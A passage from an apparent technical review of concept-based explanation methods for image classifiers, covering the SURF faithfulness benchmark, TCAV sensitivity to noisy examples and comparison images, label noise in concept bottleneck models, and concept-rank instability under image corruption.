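|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure gave the random scores a perfect result because it doesn't use relevance scores. It rebuilds the activation from the directions and coefficients and passes the result through the last layer. It can therefore test whether a set of concepts covers the activation, but it cannot test relevance scores. Kůr and colleagues' fidelity error, described in the section on completeness, has the same limit.

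ConceptSHAP's measure gave its best result when everything was random. It also failed on the perfect explanation, where it recovered the network's top class only 9% of the time. Its extra network may have trained badly, but a user couldn't distinguish that from a bad explanation.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. One method, CDISCO, finds its directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

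| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The last four rows look especially bad because their logit errors are all higher than 3.17, the error of the fully random explanation in the earlier check. Even the best method had trouble reproducing the order of the classes below the top one. The rank correlation between the rebuilt and real class orders was 0.366 for the autoencoder and below 0.15 for the rest.

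Using more concepts didn't reliably reduce the errors. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD did better than MCD with few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number grew. Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD more faithful in their deletion test, so the two kinds of test can rank the methods differently.

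The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the comparison on two other networks.

| Method | VGG11: probability error | VGG11: same top class | InceptionV3: probability error | InceptionV3: same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| MCD | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
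| ICE | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |

The autoencoder still has the lowest probability error, but it often predicts a different class than the network does. ICE does better than MCD on VGG11 but clearly worse on InceptionV3. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD reached 96.6% accuracy and the autoencoder 81.9%. A user who wants to explain a particular network therefore can't assume that the method that did best on ResNet-50 will also do best on theirs.

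### What the errors include

Part of the error comes from the relevance scores' units. SURF multiplies each concept's amount by its relevance score, which makes sense only if the score is a weight. But CRAFT's Sobol index is a share of variance, and a TCAV score is a share of images. For example, the van photo from the section on mixtures had a mean wheel coefficient of 0.75, a mean road coefficient of 1 and a bias of 0.25, and the network's score was 4.5.

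| Relevance score | Wheel | Road | Rebuilt class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for the class | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Sobol index | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The concepts and coefficients are the same in all three rows. Because the last layer is linear, a step towards a concept has the same effect in every photo. The TCAV score is the share of photos in which that step raises the class score, so it is always 0 or 1, and here both TCAV scores are 1. Kumar and Ahuja used Sobol indices for CRAFT and describe ICE's scores as coming from TCAV. If those scores were the usual TCAV shares, the benchmark did not test the weights that ICE can compute exactly at this layer.

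Scores that are too small make the probabilities too even. If a network gives its top class a probability of about 0.89, an explanation that spreads its probability evenly over 101 classes has an error of about 0.88. CRAFT's error was close to this, at 0.878, yet it found the right top class in 90.6% of the photos, so much of its error probably comes from the scale of its scores. Fitting one scaling factor per method before the comparison would show how much.

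CRAFT also introduces error because its coefficients and Sobol indices are never negative, so no concept can lower a rebuilt class score. A network can easily give "police van" a negative score for a photo of a flamingo, but CRAFT cannot represent a negative score.

The flamingo also illustrates the cause that Kumar and Ahuja emphasise. Most of these methods find the concepts for "police van" in photos of police vans, but SURF uses them to rebuild the van score for every photo in the test set. CRAFT and ICE therefore have to represent a flamingo as a mixture of wheels, lettering and road. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what raised the van score in a photo of a van, but it does matter to someone who asks why the network chose "police van" over "ambulance", because the answer depends on both scores. Reporting separate errors for the predicted class, the runner-up and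 the rest would serve both readers.

Agreement on the top class is a weak test of relevance scores. In the check with random scores, the rebuilt top class still matched the network's in 97.5% of cases because the directions were right. ICE's 98.9% agreement is therefore evidence that its concepts separate the classes on this network, but hardly any evidence of how much each concept matters.

MCD's relevance scores are the network's own weights along each direction, so its error is exactly what its residual would have contributed and does not come from the units. Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero, which is reasonable because a reader can't interpret it. However, SURF gives each of the many directions in an MCD concept its own weight, so five concepts can involve far more than five numbers, which a reader could hardly sum in their head.

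Kumar and Ahuja point out that SURF covers only the last layer, because the layers above an earlier cut are not linear. SURF therefore can't test ACE at the layer Ghorbani and colleagues used, and the benchmark leaves ACE out. The benchmark also leaves out FACE, though Bhusal and colleagues designed FACE to preserve the class probabilities. *FaCT* avoids the need for a surrogate by building the concepts into a new model, so it doesn't help explain a network already in use. In the new model, a user can trace each concept's contribution from any layer to the class score.

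### Dead salmon and random networks

The autoencoder's low error also doesn't mean it found the patterns the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which is the kind in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, recovered 43%, mostly the common ones.

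Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing the model's behaviour through the concepts. If random directions do this well, a good result on such tests is weak evidence for the learned directions.

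*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a similar comparison with the network itself. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photos, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

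The proposed remedy is to apply the explanation method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The copies need no training, so the test takes fairly little compute.

The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* all use language models. In one, simple classifiers predict the sentiment of film reviews from a model's activations. They did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on the random copies of the model. The words of a review carry much of its sentiment, and enough of that information survives random layers for a classifier to detect it.

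Something similar probably happens with images. Patches of sky already look alike in the photos, and a random CNN would give them similar activations, so k-means could find a "sky" cluster in a network that has learned nothing. The coherence of grounding elements therefore probably comes partly from the photos. The SURF results don't rule this out, because SURF measures how well the relevance scores reproduce the model's output. A random network's class weights would get a perfect SURF result, since they correctly describe the network's computation even though it is meaningless.

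*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating random networks is a weak test, because several explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Suppose two units both copy the same input, and the output is on whenever either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only one of the units, whichever it is, predicts the output perfectly. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so deletion can't show that both matter. Forcing each unit on in turn while the input is off does show that both are connected to the output, because the output turns on each time.

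### Hide and Seek: choosing the filling

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also uses deletion but aims to improve it. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. The user names a concept, such as "smiling". SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, then finds the 50 photos that best fit the word and the patches in each where the concept appears, usually about 7% of the image.

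Hide and Seek then fills those patches in seven ways: blur, black, white, an average colour, reversed hues, random noise and blurred noise. For each photo, it subtracts SigLIP's vector for each filled version from the vector for the original, and keeps the filling whose difference points most nearly in the concept's direction, as the one that best removes the concept. This deals with incomplete deletion more carefully than a fixed colour does, but removal is measured with SigLIP, and the classifier may still respond to what is left. The filled photos can also be unlike the training images.

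The local relevance score is the drop in the class probability. For the global score, Tokas and colleagues divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, so a concept with erratic results ranks lower. A concept with an average drop of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 2, while one with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30 scores only 0.5. This is sensible if the variation comes from bad masks. But the division also lowers the score of a concept that matters a great deal in some photos and very little in others, such as lettering that determines the class only when nothing else identifies the van.

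Tokas and colleagues compared the rankings with reference scores based on hand-drawn or automatically generated outlines of each concept. On a ResNet-18 trained on faces, the correlation was 0.615 for Hide and Seek and 0.319 for TCAV. On everyday scenes, it was 0.315 for Hide and Seek and 0.030 for TCAV. However, the reference scores come from blacking out the outlined area and measuring the drop in probability, so they have the faults of deletion and are biased towards a method that also works by deletion.

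Tokas and colleagues recognised this problem and added a test much like the caption experiment. They added a coloured block, one colour per class, to some of the training images and trained a classifier at each of 11 levels, from 0% to 100% of images. As the blocks become more common, the classifier can rely on them and ignore the real content, so the scores of ordinary concepts should fall on average. Hide and Seek's scores correlated with the classifier's dependence on real content at 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant.

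TCAV tracked the captions but not the blocks. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues scored the caption itself as a concept, whereas Tokas and colleagues averaged over ordinary concepts and never scored the block. When the network stops using a concept, the drop in probability shrinks, but the TCAV score can stay high because it ignores the size of effects.

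## Noise in the examples that define a concept

One stray image among the examples of a concept can change the concept's TCAV score. In the worked example from the section on ACE, three wheel segments had activations (4, 1), (5, 1) and (6, 1), and the random images averaged (1, 1). If a sky segment with activation (1, 5) ends up in the wheel cluster, the cluster's mean moves from (5, 1) to (4, 2), and the difference of means changes from (4, 0) to (3, 1). The gradients of the van score in the four van photos were (0.5, −0.2), (0.3, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.3). The table gives their dot products with both difference vectors, each scaled to length one.

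| Van photo | Derivative, clean cluster | Derivative, with the sky segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score rises only because the weak negative derivative in photo 3 becomes a weaker positive one. A reader would take the new score to mean that more "wheel" raises the van score in every photo. The average derivative, which takes the size of the effect into account, falls by about 12%.

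The damage depends on the share of stray segments in the cluster. Photo 3 changes sign once more than a fifth of the cluster shows sky, so one sky segment among 30 wheels would leave the score at 0.75. If half the cluster shows sky, photo 3 counts as positive and photo 4 as negative, so the score is 0.75 again, although the direction now points as much towards sky as towards wheels. An unchanged TCAV score is therefore poor evidence that a concept is clean. ACE keeps only the segments nearest the centre, which would usually remove a lone sky segment, but many sky segments would pull the centre towards them.

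### Adding random images on purpose

De Santis and colleagues tested how carefully Visual-TCAV users need to collect examples. They used a ResNet50V2 and two concepts: "striped" for zebras, with 120 example images, and "steeple" for churches, with 75. Reducing the examples to 30 changed the relevance scores by less than 0.01 on average, and even five images gave a rough estimate.

They then mixed random images into the examples. A few made little difference. In the worst case, with 30 random images added to 30 real examples, the scores rose slightly, partly because Visual-TCAV scales its concept maps by the typical response of the examples. When half of the examples don't show the concept, that typical response falls, and a new photo's response looks stronger by comparison.

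This seems to contradict the wheel example, but the two cases differ in several ways. The wheel cluster had only three good examples, so one stray segment made up a quarter of it. TCAV also counts signs, while Visual-TCAV keeps the size of each contribution. And the stray images in the test came from the same pool as the random images that Visual-TCAV subtracts. If they make up a share p of the examples, the expected difference of means is

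(1 − p) × μ(concept) + p × μ(random) − μ(random) = (1 − p) × [μ(concept) − μ(random)]

Unrelated images shorten the CAV but don't change its direction, and Visual-TCAV rescales it anyway. The sky segment did change the CAV's direction, because it lay far from the random mean. A search for "striped" that returns many plain shirts would probably change it too. The experiment is good evidence that Visual-TCAV tolerates unrelated images, but it didn't include stray images that share a theme.

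### How many random images to use

The random images that the concept examples are compared with also cause TCAV scores to vary. The same network and concept can get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random images grows.

The argument is simplest for the difference of means. If the concept images stay fixed, only the average of the random activations varies between runs, and an average of N independent values has 1/N times the variance of a single value:

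variance of the CAV = variance of one random activation / N

Both variances are sums over all channels. Suppose there are two channels, each with a variance of 16 among the random images, for a total of 32. With 10 random images, the CAV's variance is 3.2, and its typical error is the square root of that, about 1.8. This is almost half the length of the wheel direction (4, 0). With 100 images, the typical error is about 0.6.

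Trained classifiers have no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that these classifiers' weights also approach a limit as N grows, and that the variance around this limit falls as 1/N. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random activations lie on all sides of the concept's mean. In experiments, they varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for image classifiers and for models that process text, tables, or images together with text.

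In most experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same or soon levelled off, even as the CAV became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose derivative along the limiting direction is zero or almost zero. If the derivative is exactly zero, the remaining error in the CAV determines the sign, and a tiny error can flip that sign as easily as a large one. With four photos, one of them borderline, the score would keep switching between two values 0.25 apart, however many random images the user added.

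Their advice therefore depends on what the user needs. For a stable CAV, such as one used to remove a shortcut from a network, they recommend the difference of means with as many random images as practical. Doubling N halves the variance. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images into several sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They give no universal value for N, since the variance also depends on the layer and the software settings.

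However, the sets should not be too small. If a photo's true derivative is positive but only half as large as the typical error, it counts as positive in about 69% of runs. Averaging thousands of runs would give that photo a stable score of about 0.69, when an exact CAV would give 1. Repeated runs also use the same concept images, so if the sky segment is among them, every run contains the same error, and neither the average nor TCAV's significance test will reveal it.

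### The choice of comparison images

More random images bring the CAV closer to its limit, but the limit itself depends on what kind of images they are. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector and derive its average and its spread. For the difference of means, with n concept images and N comparison images,

expected CAV = μ(concept) − μ(comparison)

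covariance of the CAV = Σ(concept) / n + Σ(comparison) / N

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in each group. Larger n and N reduce the second quantity and leave the first unchanged.

For example, suppose a user compares the three clean wheel segments with photos of kitchens instead of random photos. Kitchens contain round pans but no sky, so let their activations average (3, 0). The direction becomes (5, 1) − (3, 0) = (2, 1), and the derivatives in the four van photos are proportional to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The TCAV score is 1.00, the same as with the stray sky segment, even though every example shows a wheel. Adding more kitchen photos would not correct the score.

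One direction distinguishes wheels from photos in general and the other distinguishes them from kitchens, so neither is simply wrong. But a user who sees only the grounding elements and the score can't tell which comparison the score depends on. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of comparison images rather arbitrary and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. A concept explanation should therefore state what the comparison images were, and repeating the calculation with a second set from a different source is worthwhile. Deliberately altered inputs can also shift concept scores.

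### Why a classifier's weights can point elsewhere

With a trained classifier, the CAV can be wrong even if every label is right and the comparison images are suitable. Two photos of skin lesions have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), because the second is brighter. Adding a timestamp to each photo raises the first channel by 2, which gives (3, 1) and (5, 3). The difference of means is

(4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0)

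which is exactly the effect of the timestamp.

As in the earlier example with wheels and brightness, a classifier cancels the brightness by subtracting the second channel from the first. Training a support vector machine on these four photos therefore gives the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction of the timestamp's effect.

This can reverse a TCAV score. Suppose the gradient of the class score is (0.2, 0.5) in every photo. Adding the timestamp raises the class score by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the difference of means correctly gives a TCAV score of 1. Along the classifier's direction, the derivative is proportional to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly suggests that the timestamp lowers the class score in every photo.

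Pahde and colleagues call their alternative a pattern-based CAV. It measures how each channel changes with the concept label:

CAV = covariance(activation, label) / variance(label)

For yes-or-no labels, a pattern-based CAV is the difference of means. Each channel gets its value separately, so a channel that only helps to cancel brightness gets zero. Pattern-based CAVs also need no tuning, whereas a classifier's direction depends on how strongly its training penalises large weights. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a kind of linear classifier, also approaches the difference of means when the penalty is very strong.

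Pahde and colleagues checked the effect on TCAV with artificial pictures of birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts were random. A network therefore had to use the defining part, whose TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks they tested when they used pattern-based CAVs, but on only one when they used classifier weights. This measure is lenient because it ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5. A score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, although it would mean that the network treats the defining part as evidence against its class.

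They also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp's direction. In a VGG16 network, 62% of the relevance lay on the timestamp before the correction. That share fell to between 54% and 60% with CAVs from four kinds of classifier, and to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, whose direction is more accurate. An accurate direction doesn't guarantee that the correction works, though. On the two other networks, no CAV reduced the share by more than three percentage points.

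*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several such correction methods when data were scarce and the shortcut was closely tied to the class. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one trains the network on edited images and doesn't use CAVs, so this ranking is not evidence for or against pattern-based CAVs.

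The difference of means cancels unrelated variation only if that variation is the same, on average, with and without the concept. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, smiling faces usually carry a bold watermark and other faces a faint one, so a pattern-based CAV for the watermark, computed from the whole dataset, would include part of the smile. They avoid this by taking both sets of images from the same class. In the timestamp example, if the photos with timestamps had also been brighter, say with activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), the difference would have been (3, 1), the same faulty direction that the sky segment produced.

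### When another dataset gives another explanation

Whole collections of images can also differ in this way. The probe dataset is the set of labelled images on which researchers measure concepts and their importance. Ramaswamy and colleagues had shown that the explanation of a single network can change drastically with the probe dataset. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a network that classifies scenes such as coasts and runways, using two common photo collections, ADE20K and PASCAL.

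For each of 50 scenes, about 730 concepts were ranked by importance, and each rank was divided by the number of concepts to give a score from 0 to 1. With TCAV, a concept's score differed by 0.41 on average between the two collections. Two random rankings would differ by about 0.33, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the 0.41 covers only concepts with some importance.

Noisy CAVs can't account for all of the shift. The researchers also computed a reference explanation from human labels of the concepts in each photo, without using CAVs, and it also shifted by 0.41. If a collection has few photos of boats, it provides little evidence of how boats affect the score for "coast", however well the method recognises them.

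Piratla and colleagues therefore include this uncertainty in the calculation. Their method, U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), uses CLIP to rate how well each concept's name fits each photo. It then finds the direction in the network's activations that best reproduces these ratings. If the fit is still bad, U-ACE assigns the concept a large error, since the network may not represent the concept or the concept may be hard to see. Finally, it fits the class scores as a weighted sum of the concepts, keeping the weights of uncertain concepts small.

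In a simplified case, the effect is approximately

importance = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

where u is the concept's average direction, w is the class's weight vector, σ² is the uncertainty in the direction and λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Let u · w and u · u both be 1 and λ be 1. A concept with no uncertainty gets an importance of 1, and one with σ² = 3 gets 0.25. Ordinary regression has no such term. Its estimates scatter more widely as σ grows, so in a long list some irrelevant concepts will score highly by chance. One of the other methods they tested, for instance, had "candlestick" among the top ten concepts for a runway.

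U-ACE reduced the average difference between the two collections to 0.19, compared with 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods based on CLIP. It is more stable partly because it gives scores near zero to concepts that are rare in either collection. A low score can therefore mean either that a concept is unimportant or that there is too little evidence, so readers need to see the uncertainty as well as the score.

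Piratla and colleagues also searched for known shortcuts in 40 ImageNet classes, using a list of 2,020 words. U-ACE ranked the shortcut among its top ten concepts for 25 classes, and the two other methods did so for 22 and 14. The test didn't measure how many of the other top concepts were wrong. U-ACE doesn't account for concepts that CLIP recognises badly, which could matter for medical images.

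### Wrong concept labels

Even within one dataset, people sometimes mark a concept as present when it is absent, or the reverse. If these mistakes are random, they shorten a difference of means without changing its direction, for the same reason that random images do. If the concept is present in half of the images, the CAV keeps 60% of its length when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 20% when 40% are flipped. The random variation stays about the same, so with 40% flipped, a user would need roughly 25 times as many images to estimate the direction as precisely as with correct labels.

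Label noise affects rare concepts more than common ones. If a concept is present in 10% of images and 40% of the labels are wrong, 42% of the images carry the label, but only one in seven of those shows the concept. The CAV shrinks to about 7% of its noise-free length.

In a concept bottleneck model, wrong concept labels also damage the predictions, because the model learns to predict classes from the labelled concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this by randomly flipping concept labels in a collection of bird photos with 200 species and 112 concepts, and in a collection of animal photos. Corrupting the class labels as well did only slightly more harm than corrupting the concept labels alone.

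| Labels flipped | Birds: concepts correct | Birds: species correct | Animals: concepts correct | Animals: class correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

The errors for birds are spread unevenly across concepts, which the average concept accuracy doesn't show. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, and right about the rest 98.6% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer learn rare but informative concepts, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

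In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all vulnerable ones. For Le Conte's sparrow, the top concepts stayed in mostly the same order when 20% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, "grey back" lost almost all its weight and irrelevant concepts gained some. That explanation would mislead a reader about both the bird and the model's reliability.

Correcting the predicted concepts after training doesn't fully repair a model trained on wrong labels. Given the true concepts in place of its predictions, a model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds, but one trained with 40% wrong labels identified only 53.1%, because it had also learned the wrong connections between concepts and species. When 20% of the labels were wrong, a training method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters raised species accuracy from 50.4% to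 54.2%. This recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, so checking the labels of rare concepts is probably a better use of effort.

### Concepts that occur together

Even with correct labels and plenty of images, a concept the network doesn't use can get a high score if it often occurs with something the network does use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that this is a fault of testing each concept separately. Suppose a network that reads brain scans relies on the patient's sex, which explains 60% of the variance in its output, and doesn't use income. If income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex, income on its own will appear to explain 0.5² × 60% = 15% of the variance. Sex and income together would still explain only 60%.

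ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) therefore analyses all the labelled concepts and the correct answer for each image together. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of the layer's channels. It then divides the variance explained by each combination among the original concepts, starting with the concept with the largest weight. Each later concept gets only what the earlier ones left unexplained, so in the example sex gets 60% and income gets nothing. ICON also reports the share of variance that none of the concepts explains.

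Rane and colleagues used a skin-cancer classifier whose training images contained no microscope lenses. They inserted lenses into the test images and increased the correlation between "lens" and "melanoma" from 0.30 to 0.94. The network can't have learned to rely on the lens, so the lens's importance should be zero. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. A linear classifier trained to detect the lens from the activations assigned it up to 12%, and this share rose with the correlation. CAVs also assigned it substantial importance, even pattern-based CAVs, which correct for variation unrelated to the concept but not for variation that accompanies it.

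On brain scans, ICON identified sex as the main influence on a network that predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This test supports ICON's result better than comparing scores could, because retraining changes what the network can learn.

In simulations with known answers, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods in the layers before the output. At the output, ordinary multiple regression did slightly better, so ICON, the more complicated method, is mainly useful in the earlier layers.

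Giving shared variance to the strongest concept keeps false alarms low but can hide a real influence. If the network used both sex and income, ICON would assign their shared variance to sex and understate the influence of income. ICON also assigns variance to the correct answer, so when a shortcut almost always accompanies the disease, most of the shortcut's share could go to the disease. ICON measures how much of a layer's variation a concept explains, not how much the concept raises a class score. Rane and colleagues recommend following up with targeted tests, such as tests on images where the usual correlation doesn't hold.

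## Noise in the image being explained

Even slight noise in a photo can change its explanation. In the example from the section on ACE, the wheel and sky clusters have centres at (5, 1) and (1, 5). A new patch, perhaps showing the top of a tyre against the sky, has activation (3.2, 2.8). It is slightly closer to the wheel centre, so it counts as "wheel". If sensor noise shifts its activation to (2.9, 3.1), the patch is closer to the sky centre and counts as "sky", even though the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

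A mixture, as in NMF, changes much less. The table uses the two centres as concept directions.

| | Clean patch (3.2, 2.8) | Noisy patch (2.9, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster | wheel | sky |
| Amount of wheel in the mixture | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| Amount of sky in the mixture | 0.45 | 0.525 |

Each amount changes by only 0.075, so a contribution calculated from it also changes only slightly. But the two concepts swap order, so a reader who sees only the top concept would think the explanation had changed completely.

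A little noise can also sharply change the mixture of concepts when two of them point in nearly the same direction. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the activation (2, 0.1) contains one unit of each concept. If noise raises the second channel by 0.1, the activation becomes (2, 0.2), which contains two units of the second concept and none of the first. Overlapping concepts, which Bianchi and colleagues noticed in CRAFT's results, could therefore make an explanation unstable as well as repetitive.

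### Three models and ten kinds of damage

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the most detailed measurements. It tests three concept bottleneck models on corrupted photos. All three use CLIP's image encoder to turn a photo into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. A concept layer converts the embedding into one score per concept, and a final linear layer computes the class scores.

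One of the models, DCBM, gets its concepts by clustering. Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, take about 50 training photos per class, find objects and parts with a segmentation network, and crop the photo around each one. They group the crops' embeddings with k-means, and each cluster centre c becomes a concept. This resembles ACE, but DCBM doesn't assign a new photo to a single cluster. It gives the photo's embedding x a score for every concept:

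score = (x · c) / |c|²

Noise would lower the example patch's wheel score from 0.72 to 0.68 and raise its sky score from 0.66 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues use the most central crop of each cluster instead of the mean, so that every concept corresponds to a real picture.

The other two are a label-free model and a post-hoc model. On ImageNet, both take their concepts from a list of 4,589 written descriptions, which CLIP can compare with images, while DCBM has 2,048 concepts. The researchers also used smaller sets of concepts on CUB, a set of photos of 200 bird species.

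The researchers corrupted the test photos in ten ways. Four were common kinds of degradation, namely motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitated faulty or dirty cameras, with effects such as dead pixels, missing lines and specks of dust. Each type of corruption had five levels of severity. For example, salt-and-pepper noise affected about 1% of the pixels at the mildest level and 22% at the harshest. The researchers ran both the clean and corrupted versions of every photo through the same model and compared the results at each stage. None of the models had been trained on corrupted photos.

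The table gives averages over the ten corruptions at the highest severity. The top concept is the one with the highest score after standardization, a rescaling described below. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that all concepts kept their order.

| | DCBM | Label-free | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: accuracy, clean and corrupted | 70%, 27% | 75%, 35% | 72%, 32% |
| ImageNet: photos whose top concept changed | 91% | 83% | 82% |
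| ImageNet: rank correlation of concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CUB: accuracy, clean and corrupted | 76%, 16% | 75%, 23% | 78%, 29% |
| CUB: photos whose top concept changed | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| CUB: rank correlation of concepts | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet, only about one of a photo's five leading concepts typically remained after the image was corrupted. The average cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings was 0.72, and it was still 0.59 under Gaussian noise, the most harmful corruption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the embedding largely keeps its direction and that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores.

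That conclusion is only partly convincing. A cosine similarity of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees, far more than in the wheel-and-sky example. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings without using concepts. At the middle severity, it lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, and the three concept models lost between 22 and 25, so most of the loss on ImageNet probably comes from the embedding. On CUB, the linear classifier lost 22 points and the concept models lost 27 to 41, so for birds the concept layers seem to make the models more sensitive to noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the accuracy lost at each stage.

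### A cockatoo that became an egret

DCBM correctly classified an ImageNet photo of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. When about 7% of the pixels were missing, a person could still recognise the bird, but DCBM classified it as an American egret, another white bird. The score of the concept that had ranked first fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058.

The final layer doesn't use this number directly. It uses the standardized score, which is the score's distance from its average over the training photos, in units of its usual spread:

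standardized score = (score − average) / spread

The drop of 0.00008 was nearly three times the spread for this concept, which was about 0.00003, so the standardized score fell from +4.4 to +1.6. A concept's contribution to a class is its standardized score multiplied by the class's weight for it, so the cockatoo class lost much of its support from this concept.

The scores are so small because DCBM passes them through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If 2,048 concepts share the total almost equally, each gets about 1/2,048, or 0.0005. Tiny differences between these scores distinguish one photo from another, and noise can easily cause changes just as large. Zhang and colleagues say this is why DCBM's concepts changed order more than those of the other two models, which have no softmax.

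The small numbers make the effect look stranger than it is. Dividing every score by 1,000 would also divide its spread by 1,000, so the standardized scores would stay the same. The cockatoo's concept moved by almost three times its normal variation between photos. The two models without a softmax also changed their top concept in more than 80% of ImageNet photos. DCBM differs from them in taking its concepts from crops, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference in results comes from the softmax.

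The softmax also means that someone monitoring the size of DCBM's concept scores would notice almost nothing, because the scores always add up to 1. Even at the harshest severity, the length of the score vector changed by less than 0.1%, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread, changed by less than 0.001. Such measures can miss a change in the order of the concepts. If two concepts with scores of 0.00052 and 0.00046 swap values, the sum, length and entropy stay exactly the same.

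Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the ranks. They had the clean original of each corrupted photo for comparison, but a camera in use provides only the corrupted photo. A practical monitor would need another reference, such as the usual ranking for the predicted class, and nobody has shown that this would catch the failures.

### Which concepts are fragile

Some concepts move much more than others. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues define a per-concept shift score:

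d = average of |score in the corrupted photo − score in the clean photo|

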